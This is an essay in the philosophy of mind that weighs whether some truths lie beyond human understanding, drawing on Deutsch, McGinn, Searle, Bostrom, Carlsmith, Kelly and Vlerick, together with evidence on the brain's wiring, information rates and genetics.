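
There may also be more to understanding than explanation. The physicist Howard Barnum (2012), who reviewed *The Beginning of Infinity*, suspects that Deutsch overrates explanation compared with other uses of reason. This could matter for McGinn's bat. If a scientist had traced every step in the bat's brain and still did not know what echolocation is like, Deutsch would count that as a failure to explain, while others would say that she had explained everything and lacked only acquaintance with the experience.

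### Whether an unthinkable truth would be magic

Deutsch rejects the idea that some truths may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond Rees's chimpanzee. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply at length. He argues that if our brains lack speed or memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. To claim that we could never understand something even with such help is, he says, "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural", and we might as well have kept the Greek myths. He told Cowen that a world with a barrier to understanding would be no different from one in which Zeus decided everything beyond the barrier. He responds similarly to Haldane's remark about the queerness of the universe.

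The comparison with magic is a fair complaint about anyone who uses the limits of the mind to protect a doctrine from criticism, because a person who says that some realm is beyond understanding can put whatever he likes there. But McGinn's property P, which is supposed to account for consciousness, involves no miracles. A cat can't understand a refrigerator, yet the refrigerator works by the ordinary laws of physics. Deutsch would say that cats understand nothing at all, so a cat's failure is no evidence about a being that does explain things. But that reply works only if anything able to explain at all can explain everything, so the comparison with magic can't be a reason to believe that view.

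*Book Review* also quotes his more careful argument that any change to the physical world is either impossible under the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. If some change stayed out of reach no matter what anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature, explained by a law of nature or a consequence of one. Even if we accept this argument, it shows only that the right knowledge would be enough to achieve anything physically possible, not that humans can create that knowledge. If human brains could never form the concept of P, that would be a regularity too, and its explanation might lie in how our brains work.

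### How copying could have made people creative

Wolpert asked why brains that evolved on the savanna can do modern mathematics. Deutsch answers that our ancestors needed the ability to explain in order to copy one another.

Apes can pass on skills without explaining them. Deutsch cites the psychologist Richard Byrne, who watched wild gorillas get at food that is hard to open. A gorilla takes months to learn the necessary series of movements. Some gorillas have an injury that stops them from moving a thumb, yet every time they still make a movement that the injury has made useless. Deutsch concludes that they have copied the actions without knowing what each is for.

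He thinks that more complicated skills cannot spread in this way. Nobody can copy a program directly from another person's brain, so a learner has to watch and guess. A child who sees an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with kindling must work out what the groove and the kindling are for. Most of her first guesses will be wrong, so she also has to find and correct her mistakes, and this guessing and correcting is already Popper's method. As skills such as making fire and clothing became more valuable, natural selection favoured brains that were better at acquiring them.

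On this account, people had the ability to innovate for a very long time and hardly used it. Deutsch points to hundreds of thousands of years in which technology barely changed. In a typical generation nobody gained anything from progress, so he infers that the benefits of progress cannot have driven the evolution of the brain. He thinks early societies trained their children not to have new ideas, because a culture survives when people copy it faithfully.

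If this is right, Wolpert's point about energy loses much of its force, because the ability that people later used for physics would already have justified its energy use in early human life. The same argument also answers an objection Horgan raised in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* Horgan argued that, according to science, we are animals whom natural selection designed to reproduce, not to understand black holes, and that denying this is more irrational than accepting limits. But Deutsch can accept that we are animals while denying that an ability is limited to the use it evolved for, a point McGinn concedes.

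Horgan cites quantum mechanics as evidence of a limit. Physicists accept the theory because it works, but he says hardly any of them can make sense of it. Deutsch says it makes perfect sense to him if there are many universes. Horgan asks whether an account that so few physicists find compelling is really an explanation. But physicists are arguing over several rival accounts of the theory, so their position is very different from that of Rees's chimpanzee.

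The evolutionary story is speculative. Deutsch called it his best guess when he spoke to Cowen, and admitted that there is almost no evidence about prehistoric ideas beyond stone tools. A long period with little change might equally mean that small, scattered groups lost inventions as fast as they made them. Even if the story is true, it is compatible with McGinn's view. A child who guesses why someone is gathering kindling needs ideas about wood, fire and what people want, but she might have all of these and still be unable to form the concept of P.

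### Running a program without understanding it

In 1980 Searle described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a closed room with a book of rules. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle wanted to show that running a program is not enough for understanding.

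The example also casts doubt on the inference that whoever can emulate a mind can share its thoughts. Suppose that an extraterrestrial has a thought that takes its brain 10¹¹ basic operations, and that it gives a human clerk the program. A clerk who did one operation a second without sleeping would need about 3,200 years, or forty lifetimes of eighty years. The last in a line of forty clerks could write down the final symbol without knowing that the work had been about anything. A computer that did a billion operations a second would finish in 100 seconds, but a clerk watching it still wouldn't understand the thought, so slowness isn't what prevents him from understanding it.

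A participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* thinks he could have learned in kindergarten to manipulate the symbols of logic that underlie every computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing it, and if he had forgotten a rule, he could not have worked it out again.

The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only part of the system, and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two minds, only one of which understands Chinese.

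Deutsch has good reason to side with the defenders, since he thinks a person is a running program and not the hardware that runs it. He told Cowen there was nothing to him except the program running in his brain. But this creates a difficulty for his own argument, because if my brain ran the extraterrestrial's program, then on his account the extraterrestrial would be thinking in my head. I would not be thinking its thought any more than the man in the room is speaking Chinese. The premises about computers show that a human *brain* could host any thought, but not that a human *person* could think it, because that depends on what her own program can do.

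The short 2019 argument goes straight from emulation to thought, so it fails here. Another participant in the forum discussion noticed that the longer argument in Deutsch's book may not. Deutsch would not need the separate idea of a universal explainer if he thought universal computation already gave us universal understanding.

### Finding the right program

Even a brain that can run every program has to find the ones worth running. Nobody could try even all the programs that are a thousand binary digits long, which is short for a program, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, a number with more than 300 digits. Pinker raised a similar objection with Deutsch, saying that chess alone has more possible positions than our most powerful computer could ever consider, and that people can learn about the world only as fast as they can do experiments. He suspects that intelligence consists of methods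 that suit some problems and not others, much as the body has different organs for different jobs.

Deutsch agrees about the experiments and the size of the search. But people do not try ideas at random, and he thinks they change their goals as they learn rather than search for a fixed target. In his view, each idea that survives criticism also suggests others. For example, the physicists who first studied radioactivity were not looking for a way to generate electricity, but their work led to nuclear power.

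This reply explains how people can find things in an enormous space of ideas, but it does not guarantee that they will find any particular one. Some truth might have no intermediate ideas leading to it, so nobody would ever come close enough to guess it. A visitor who knew that truth could still tell us, so this would be a failure of discovery rather than closure. We would have to guess the visitor's meaning, as Deutsch says every learner must, but she could correct our wrong guesses. The search is an argument for closure only if there are ideas that human minds would never try, whatever hints they received.

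### Fixed wiring and unequal minds

One reason to think there are such ideas is that nobody can wipe a human brain and load something else, as one can with a computer. A participant in the forum discussion suggests that fixed features, such as Chomsky's innate grammar or Kant's categories, might constrain us forever. Deutsch told Patel that an inborn program need not be permanent, since "it's there at the beginning" and may change later. Nor does a universal computer need to be wiped, since a laptop whose original software nobody can delete will still run new programs on top of it. A person can also run new programs with pencil and paper, but like Searle's man, she would be following rules that may mean nothing to her. The important question is whether she can come to *understand* in new ways while the old wiring stays in place, and we cannot answer it from the design of computers.

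Patel cited a survey that put between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, and asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. If they could not, it would seem that not all humans are universal explainers. Deutsch answered that, apart from cases of brain damage, the obstacle is what people have learned and what they want. He compared them with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel objected that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that much of the difference between people is inborn. Deutsch thought the similarity might be due to something nobody had measured, such as how adults respond to a child's appearance.

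He did not need to defend so much. People could differ from birth in how quickly they learn and how much they can keep in mind, and still all be able to understand the same things given enough time and help. But if some healthy adults could never follow an argument that others can, even with unlimited time and the best teachers, Deutsch's claim would fail for them. The figures Patel quoted do not show which is true, because neither a literacy survey nor an IQ test measures what a person could learn in unlimited time.

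### Whether the ability to explain comes in levels

The argument depends on the step from explaining some things to being able to explain everything. Turing's discovery and Deutsch's proof concern what machines can compute. One could accept both, and accept that the brain is a universal computer, and still think that the program it runs can produce only some explanations.

The best reason for ruling out a mind that can explain some things but not others is that guessing and criticising work on any subject. People have used this method on tides, diseases and prime numbers. They can also use it on their own thinking, notice that an old concept is causing trouble, and invent a new one. Such a mind would have a limit only if there were ideas that it could neither guess nor build up to from ideas it already had, and so far nobody has identified one. McGinn would say that P, the property he thinks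 explains how the brain produces consciousness, is such an idea. Fodor would add that people build new concepts only out of old ones, so a method that works on any subject may still be limited by the concepts people start with.

Deutsch is more cautious about this step than his conclusions suggest. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he calls it "conceivable" that there are levels of universality below that of the universal explainer. He knows of no plausible argument that there are, and "tentatively" assumes that there are none, because humans seem to have acquired attributes such as creativity and consciousness all at once. But he also describes our ancestors as the only known case of thought starting anywhere in the universe, and a single case cannot show whether thinking comes in one form or several.

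Patel offered the cat as a possible second case. A cat may climb onto a counter and jump at a door handle to open the door without ever having seen this done, which looks like a guess followed by a test. If the cat is creative within narrow limits, humans might be creative within wider ones. Deutsch replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for dealing with new surroundings, and that a wolf likewise runs through a forest it has never seen without needing to explain anything. If he is right about the cat, we know of no creature that can explain some things but not others. That would remove one piece of evidence for intermediate levels, but it would not show that they are impossible.

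Deutsch's comments to Patel about apes bear more directly on the human case. He guessed that one could give an ape a fully human mind by making intricate changes to its neurons, even though it has much less memory than we do. If so, an ape's brain already has the kind of hardware that thinking needs, and its program is what keeps it from understanding quantum theory. Universal hardware therefore doesn't guarantee that we can understand everything, and someone who knew how might be able to improve our program as Deutsch imagines improving the ape's. He would answer that only speed and memory are left to improve, because the human program can already explain anything, but this assumes the claim he set out to prove.

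## Two views of how much room there is above the human brain

Deutsch thinks another mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory. Some people expect much greater differences, while others suspect that thinking has a limit and that humans are already close to it. Most of them write about artificial intelligence, because a better mind would most likely be a machine, but much of their argument applies to any mind made of matter.

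### Faster, larger and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that there is a great deal of room above the human brain, and he describes three forms that a far superior mind could take. One is a speed superintelligence, which does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a simulated human brain running ten thousand times as fast as the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of work.

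A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any group that exists now. Companies and scientific communities already combine minds in this way to a modest extent. They are good at problems that people can divide up, such as building a spacecraft, and worse at problems that one person has to hold in her head. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced anything to match Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

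A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and also much cleverer. To argue that such a mind is possible, Bostrom points to abilities that some people lack. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, though they are normal in most other ways. Their brains have plenty of processing power but lack some specialised circuit. Bostrom infers that there may be talents no human has, because nobody has the circuits for them. He also infers that a mind with no more computing power than ours could have these talents and gain enormously from them.

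Of the three forms, only this one clearly allows for a difference in kind, but the example doesn't establish one. A woman with amusia can compare the scores of two tunes, or measure their pitches with an instrument, and find out that the tunes are the same. In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, she has representational access to the fact even though she cannot hear it. If the talents we lack are like the one she lacks, we may be slow and clumsy about some things without being closed to them.

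Bostrom also suggests that humans are probably the least clever species that could have started a technological civilisation. Culture changes much faster than genes. If intelligence rose gradually in our lineage, our ancestors would have started a civilisation fairly soon after they became clever enough, and evolution would have had little time to make them cleverer. This would put us near the bottom of the range of civilised minds, but it doesn't tell us how far the range extends. Deutsch could agree with Bostrom's suggestion. If only a universal explainer can start a technological civilisation, the least clever species to do so can already understand whatever can be understood, and a cleverer one would just be quicker.

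### Neurons and chips

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that human abilities are nowhere near any hard limit. Even when people work in groups and use technology, their thinking depends on the brain, which he calls "an extremely specific and limited organ". It has to fit inside a skull, run on little energy and use slow components. Other physical systems could escape some or all of these constraints, so he thinks it very likely that they could learn, reason and solve problems much better than we can. He also cites differences in ability among people and among species, and machines that already beat people at particular tasks.

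Bostrom had compared brains with computers one property at a time. The table gives figures that Carlsmith reports, some of them from Bostrom, along with a few newer ones.

| Property | Human brain | Electronic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which one component can act | At most some hundreds of times a second | 2 billion times a second in Bostrom's comparison, and about 6 billion in the fastest desktop processors now |
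| Speed of signals | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second for light, or about 200 million in glass fibre |
| Size | About 1.4 litres | As large as a warehouse |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 1,000 watts for a single Nvidia B200 chip |

Computers also have more reliable parts than brains. They don't tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades, and people can copy and edit them easily.

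The table compares the tick of a computer's clock with the firing of a neuron, which is why the computer looks ten million times as fast as the brain. A processor may add two numbers in one tick, while a neuron may combine signals from thousands of others before it fires, and about a hundred billion neurons work at the same time. If each of 10¹⁵ connections between neurons passes on a signal a hundred times a second, the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is also the upper estimate that *Artificial Stupidity* attributes to Bostrom. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ arithmetical operations a second in 2022, so by this crude count they are about ten times as fast as a brain. A computer's lead is much greater in work where each step depends on the one before, because a chain of neurons firing in turn can complete only a few hundred steps a second.

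The brain does better on energy. Erasing a bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies, whose visual system uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit. That is more than ten million times the minimum, but much less than a modern computer uses. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the human brain at only 1.26 times the minimum, which would leave almost no room for improvement. But this figure depends on a rough model of how much information the brain erases, while the blowfly figure comes from experiments, so I would not conclude that neurons are close to the physical limit.

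More speed does not necessarily give a mind new thoughts. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, adapts a remark by the writer Vernor Vinge and points out that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. The hardware figures are therefore good evidence that a mind could exceed ours in degree. They support a difference in kind only if some thought requires holding more in mind at once than a human can. People can keep about seven items in working memory, according to a classic estimate, so nobody could follow a proof unaided if it required attending to a thousand at once. Mathematicians get around this limit by writing long proofs down and checking them a few lines at a time. A difference in kind would therefore require a truth that nobody can break into such pieces, which is close to what McGinn claims about consciousness.

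### Ten bits a second

Some evidence suggests that human thinking is slow even for a brain. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, so twenty answers can pick out one thing from about a million (2²⁰). In Twenty Questions, a player takes a few seconds to think of something, and a good guesser can often find it in twenty questions. The player has therefore chosen among about a million things in a few seconds, a rate of 10 bits a second or less.

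Zheng and Meister apply the same reasoning to existing records of what people can do. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, so she types at about 10 bits a second. If she has to type random characters, each of which carries more information, she slows down sharply. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard she strikes the keys because it doesn't affect the text.

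To test whether slow fingers explain the low rate, they also look at how fast people take in information. In one contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 11.8 bits a second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second, and the one for memorising strings of 0s and 1s took in about 5.

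The eye collects far more than this. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so the brain uses roughly one bit in every hundred million. They find no good explanation for why a whole person is so slow, when a single neuron in the cortex can also transmit about 10 bits a second. Neurons are reliable enough, since one fibre of the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a thousandth of a second. The brain also has plenty of them, and the front part of the human cortex alone has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit fly brains. The problem seems to be that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering a thousand at once would give them a huge advantage.

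The figure of 10 bits a second varies with the task and with what one counts. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits a second to as many as 50 for recognising objects. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) reports that speech carries about 39 bits a second if one counts its sounds and about 13 if one counts its words. *The restless brain* cites an older estimate of 100 bits a second or less for conscious awareness. The rate may not be fixed either, since *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (Lam and Zénon, 2021) found that people process more information when a tracking task gets harder. All these rates are still tiny compared with a billion bits a second.

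A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, though he accepts the estimate for conscious tasks. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also accepted that conscious thought has a natural speed limit, and doubted that engineers could remove it. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious, because the measurements come from people acting through their bodies on fixed tasks and so cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas that is never expressed in behaviour.

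If the estimate of 10 bits a second for conscious tasks is right, a person who took in information day and night for a hundred years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. No unaided human could learn a thousand-gigabyte theory that nobody could compress. People could store it on computers and consult parts of it, but none of them would ever go through it all. This would be a real limit on one human life, though Deutsch would count it as a limit of speed and memory.

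Zheng and Meister suggest that we follow only one train of thought at a time because we inherited this limit from early animals, whose brains steered them towards food. An animal can be in only one place, so it has no use for several routes at once. If this is right, the limit is an accident of our evolution, and a mind with a different history might follow a thousand trains of thought at once. It would work through a chess position faster than we would, but it would be doing the same kind of thinking.

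### Whether intelligence has a top

Walsh, a computer scientist, expects machines to exceed human intelligence but doubts that they will exceed it by much. Nothing can travel faster than light, and he suggests that intelligence may have limits too. He sees no reason to think that humans are at or near such a limit, or that it lies far above us.

He also explains how a mind could improve forever without getting far. If it starts with an intelligence of 1, its first improvement adds 1/2, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence will approach 2 but never reach it. Walsh thinks AI research has often followed this sort of pattern, with easy gains at the start and hard ones later. But the limit of 2 depends on the numbers he chose. If the first improvement added 9/10 and each later one added nine-tenths as much as the one before, the mind would approach ten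 times its original intelligence. Diminishing returns imply a ceiling only if they diminish fast enough, and even then the ceiling could be high.

The writer Kevin Kelly goes further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, by denying that intelligence is a single quantity. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly thinks of a mind as a mixture of many abilities, each with its own limit. He also thinks no mind can be best at everything, because improving one ability means giving up some of another. People usually assume the limit of intelligence is far above us, and he asks what evidence they have that it "is not us".

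On Kelly's own account of intelligence, humans fall short of the maximum in at least some respects. If Kelly's squirrel is better than us at remembering places, we are not at the maximum for that ability, and the same is true of arithmetic, where a pocket calculator surpasses us. Kelly also expects people to build many kinds of mind that surpass us in one way or another.

His denial that minds form a single scale is more convincing. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many settings, and that reducing it to one number would be arbitrary. But one mind can still be better than another without such a number. Carlsmith replies that houses also differ in many ways, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. A mind that surpassed another in memory, planning, learning and every other ability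 would be more intelligent on any reasonable way of combining them.

Kelly would say that trade-offs make such a mind impossible, but trade-offs apply when resources are fixed. A brain of a given size may have to give up some memory to gain attention, while a larger thinker with more energy could have more of both. The human brain has a fixed size and a limited supply of energy, which is why the best evidence for a nearby ceiling comes from biology.

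### What it would take to grow a larger brain

As a brain grows, wiring has to take up a larger share of its space. If every unit in a network has its own line to every other, a network of *U* units needs *U*(*U* − 1) lines, so 10 units need 90 lines and 100 units need 9,900. Real brains avoid this by connecting each part mainly to its neighbours, but the wiring still grows faster than the rest of the brain. In *Evolution of the human brain*, Hofman (2014) reports that white matter, the long-distance wiring, makes up 9 per cent of the brain in a pygmy marmoset and about 35 per cent in a human. He predicts that it would fill about half of a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, a little over twice the size of ours.

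Longer wires also cause delays. A signal in a thin, uninsulated nerve fibre travels at about a metre a second and would take 150 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. The fastest fibres cross the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds, but they are thick, and too many of them would push the neurons further apart and lengthen all the other wires. Jiang mentions a proposal that a small number of such fibres is enough to keep a large brain synchronised. Fibres can also be too thin. Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2005 that in a fibre less than about a tenth of a micrometre across, the random opening of a single channel in its wall can set off a false signal. Zheng and Meister's evidence that neurons are precise doesn't conflict with this, since it concerns fibres that are thick enough to work.

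Hofman calculates that a primate brain would reach its greatest processing power at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of ours. Beyond that, a larger cortex would leave less room for the rest of the brain, and its own parts would be harder to coordinate. He doubts that the size of the mother's pelvis or the supply of energy sets the limit. Blood could carry more fuel and remove more heat, and he cites an analysis in which fuel and heat become a problem only for a brain at least ten times the size of ours.

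Hofman concludes that we "have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with his own figures. Our ancestors' brains have roughly tripled in size over the past 2.5 million years, starting at about the size of a modern chimpanzee's. His model would allow the human brain to grow by almost the same factor again. The gains would shrink as the brain approached its best size, but nobody knows how much those last gains would matter.

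His limit also applies only to brains that follow the design of a primate's. Light in a glass fibre would cross a warehouse 100 metres long in half a microsecond. The fastest nerve signal takes at least two thousand times as long to cross the human cortex. Signals take some time to travel between the parts of anything made of matter, but the size at which this delay becomes a serious problem depends on the material. Walsh likewise concedes that physical limits on an electronic machine are likely to be much less strict than the biological limits on our brains.

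### The price of a better memory

Drawbacks may also explain why evolution hasn't improved the human brain without enlarging it. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a single gene, and the mice learned faster and remembered longer. If such a simple change had only benefits, one would expect it to have spread in the wild. In 2001 Feng Wei and colleagues reported that mice with the same alteration reacted more strongly to lasting pain, which is a possible drawback.

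The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria could find no limit to the memory of his patient Solomon Shereshevsky, but Shereshevsky complained that he was bad at remembering faces. A person's face looked different to him with each change of expression. Most people forget these details and remember what stays the same, which may be an advantage of ordinary memory.

A person can also concentrate too much. Suppose a woman is picking berries from bushes that each hold 100. Every minute she picks half of the remaining berries, and walking to the next bush takes three minutes. If she leaves after one minute, she gets 50 berries every four minutes, or 12.5 a minute. If she stays two minutes, she gets 75 every five minutes, or 15 a minute. If she stays ten minutes, she gets nearly all the berries on each bush but fewer than 8 a minute. A drug that made her concentrate longer would help if she tended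 to leave after one minute but hurt if she already stayed for two.

Some drug trials fit this pattern. Randall and colleagues found in 2005 that modafinil, which keeps people alert, improved performance only in volunteers with lower IQs. In 2009 Martha Farah and colleagues gave people amphetamines before a puzzle that involved finding a word that links three others. Those who had been bad at it improved, and those who had been good at it got worse. These results suggest that ordinary brains are already fairly well tuned in some respects, and that strengthening one ability alone is unlikely to produce a much better mind.

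But the brain evolved under conditions that have since changed, as Bostrom and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). A brain that used more energy might have starved its owner on the savanna, whereas many people now have more food than they need. People can also avoid some trade-offs by using tools. A notebook, for example, lets its owner store more information without weakening her memory for faces.

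### What inherited differences imply

People differ in mental ability more than one might expect if the human brain were at its biological limit. The twin studies that Patel raised with Deutsch suggest that much of the difference in IQ scores is inherited. Many genes contribute, each with a small effect. In 2018, Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the DNA of about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence. Together these associations predicted only about 5 per cent of the differences in intelligence among people in other samples.

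With so many genes involved, nobody is likely to have the best version of all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 places in the genome where a person is equally likely to get a version that slightly helps or one that slightly hurts. The average person would have 500 helpful versions, and about two-thirds of people would have between 484 and 516. Among eight billion people, the luckiest would have around 600. Someone with all 1,000 is possible but will never be born by chance, since the odds are one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The physicist Stephen Hsu argued along these lines in 2014 that humans far more intelligent than any who have lived are genetically possible.

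The calculation assumes that each helpful version adds the same amount whatever the others are. This may be roughly true within the range of people alive today but false far outside it, just as extra concentration helps the berry-picker only up to a point. Some of the versions that lower IQ may persist because they benefit other parts of the body. Between 1957 and 2005, breeders made meat chickens more than four times as heavy at the same age, far beyond the natural range, but many of the birds developed weak legs and hearts.

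Even so, the best possible combination of human genes is very likely better than any that people actually have. Many harmful gene variants are probably recent mutations that natural selection has not yet removed, and a person without them would lose nothing. So inherited variation is good evidence that the average person is below the biological limit, and fairly good evidence that the most able person is too.

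The genetic evidence is much weaker evidence that improved humans would have thoughts the rest of us couldn't understand. The differences we can observe are mostly in how fast people learn and what they discover. Very few mathematicians could have found a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but many more can follow the one Andrew Wiles found. A person with all 1,000 helpful genetic variants might find proofs that nobody else would have found, but we can't tell from the genetic evidence whether the rest of us could understand them once she had explained them.

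## Whether a fixed way of thinking puts facts out of reach

A person with a better brain might think in ways the rest of us never could, but it doesn't follow that she would know anything we couldn't find out in our own way. Vlerick thinks Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn overlook this when they infer from limits on how we think ("cognitive constraints") that some facts are beyond our reach ("cognitive closure"). He accepts that biology restricts how people think, and even that alien scientists might have theories no human could follow. But he argues that the three confuse the way a mind represents a thing with the thing itself, and what a brain can do alone with what people can do with help.

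### Two ways to find the same point

Vlerick imagines two creatures that locate points in space differently. One uses horizontal and vertical coordinates. The other divides the area into frames, then repeatedly divides the frame that contains the point into smaller ones.

Suppose the area is a square one metre across, and the point is 70 centimetres from the left edge and 40 from the bottom. The first creature represents the point as (70, 40). The second divides the square into quarters and chooses the bottom right one, then chooses the top left quarter of that, and then the top right quarter of that. After ten steps, the chosen square is less than a millimetre wide. This creature may be unable to understand a coordinate, yet it can locate the point as precisely as it likes. Real animals differ in much the same way, since bats find flies by echo and frogs find them by sight.

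Fodor's inference would work if each fact had only one accurate representation, as an object has only one reflection in a mirror. A mind that lacked that representation would then miss the fact. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whom Vlerick follows, instead compares true representations to clothes. Many garments can fit the same body, though many others don't. Vlerick doubts that Fodor, Chomsky or McGinn would defend the mirror view if asked, but he thinks their conclusion depends on it.

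The example works because both methods cover the whole square. A third creature that could represent only horizontal distance could never tell a point from the one directly above it, however finely it measured, so its way of thinking would put facts out of reach. Some constraints therefore shut out facts and others don't, and we can't tell which kind we have just from the fact that the mind has a structure. This defeats Fodor's premise that any limit on belief must exclude some important truth.

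### What people can do with help

McGinn compared our mental skills with our physical ones. People walk easily and swim with effort, he wrote, but they shouldn't attempt to fly. Vlerick replies that people do fly, in aeroplanes. In the same way, a ten-year-old with pencil and paper can solve problems that an adult couldn't solve in her head.

Some of the help comes from other people. Einstein built on the work of his contemporaries and earlier generations. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, add that probably no single scientist understands everything involved in the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle, although the scientific community does. Writing preserves what nobody could remember, and mathematics lets people reason about quantities they can't picture. Instruments turn things we can't sense into things we can, as X-ray film turns X-rays into a visible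 image. Computers track the climate's many interacting processes, which no scientist could keep in mind. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, calls such computations "externalized deductions" because they don't depend on anyone's short-term memory.

All of this could be more of the same kind of thinking. Fodor claimed that people can build new concepts only out of old ones, and a notebook doesn't obviously change that. Carey (2011) argues in *Precis of the origin of concepts* that learning can produce a system of concepts more powerful than the one it started from. Her best-known example is counting. Babies can keep track of about three objects and roughly compare larger amounts, but they have no idea of exactly seven. A small child learns "one, two, three, four" as a kind of rhyme, works out what the first few words mean over many months, and then realises that each further word means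 one more. She can now think of exactly seven, which she couldn't do with anything she had as a baby. A defender of Fodor may answer that she could not have guessed "one more" without already having that idea. Even then, she needed a list of words that other people had invented.

Rellihan (2005), in *Epistemic Boundedness and The Universality of Thought*, describes a colour-blind man who learns to pick out red things by calling red whatever his wife calls red. Rellihan thinks the man has acquired the concept of red. Vlerick disagrees, because the man still can't represent the colour as his wife does. Vlerick thinks the important point is that the man can now pick out a property in the world that his eyes don't detect. A device that measured wavelengths would let him do this without his wife's help.

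McGinn would say that the man is still missing something. In *Mysterianism Redux*, an exchange with the science writer Michael Shermer, he compares our attempts to conceive of alien experience with a blind person's attempts to conceive of colour. He has also endorsed a version of Bertrand Russell's principle that we can understand a statement only if we are acquainted with everything it is about. Taken strictly, this principle rules out too much, since nobody is acquainted with electrons. If we can understand electrons through descriptions, a blind woman can understand red as the colour of ripe tomatoes. But she still won't know what red looks like, and the colour-blind man can't learn this from his wife or the device. His example shows that people can learn about objects despite missing a sense, but not that they can know the experience itself, which is McGinn's hardest case.

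Vlerick expects McGinn to reply that some problems need a different way of thinking, which extra computing power can't provide. Vlerick answers that tools have already changed how people think. We naturally assume that time passes at the same rate everywhere, and on Vlerick's reading Kant held that the human mind could not conceive of time and space in any other way. Einstein rejected the assumption with the help of mathematics and other people's measurements. A clock on a navigation satellite gains about 38 millionths of a second a day on a clock on the ground. Light travels about 11 kilometres in 38 millionths of a second, so the system would soon be useless if engineers ignored the difference. Vlerick is willing to say that the human mind cannot grasp relativity unaided, but it obviously can with the help of such tools.

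In The Conversation, Boudry imagines alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. They might have reported that humans could never conceive of curved space-time, because human brains had evolved where space is nearly flat. The report would have been wrong for the same reason that McGinn's remark about Cro-Magnon man is wrong.

The history of science is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that a problem is closed to human thought, but it can't show that nothing is closed to us. Its examples are all problems that people have solved, so they could not include a closed one. Tools also have to deliver their results in a form that people can use, such as the picture on an X-ray film or the numbers and words from a computer. If some truth could not take any form that people can use, a better instrument would not bring it within reach.

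Boudry and colleagues answer with an analogy. An adding machine can only add, while a universal computer can do any computation that doesn't need infinite resources. They suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, and that humans with their culture may be like universal computers. This is close to Deutsch's view and faces the same objection, that a system that can grow forever may still not reach everything. They offer the analogy only as a possibility, which is enough to answer the claim that closure must follow from biology.

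### Having a true theory and making sense of it

McGinn claims that people will never have a true theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry also object that he supports this claim mainly by describing how baffling the subject is. They distinguish four situations, depending on whether people have representational access to something and whether they have a psychological grasp of a theory about it.

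| | People can grasp the theory | People cannot grasp the theory |
|---|---|---|
| **They have access to the truth** | The circulation of the blood | Quantum superposition, perhaps |
| **They are closed to the truth** | Dualism about the mind, if McGinn is right | The true theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |

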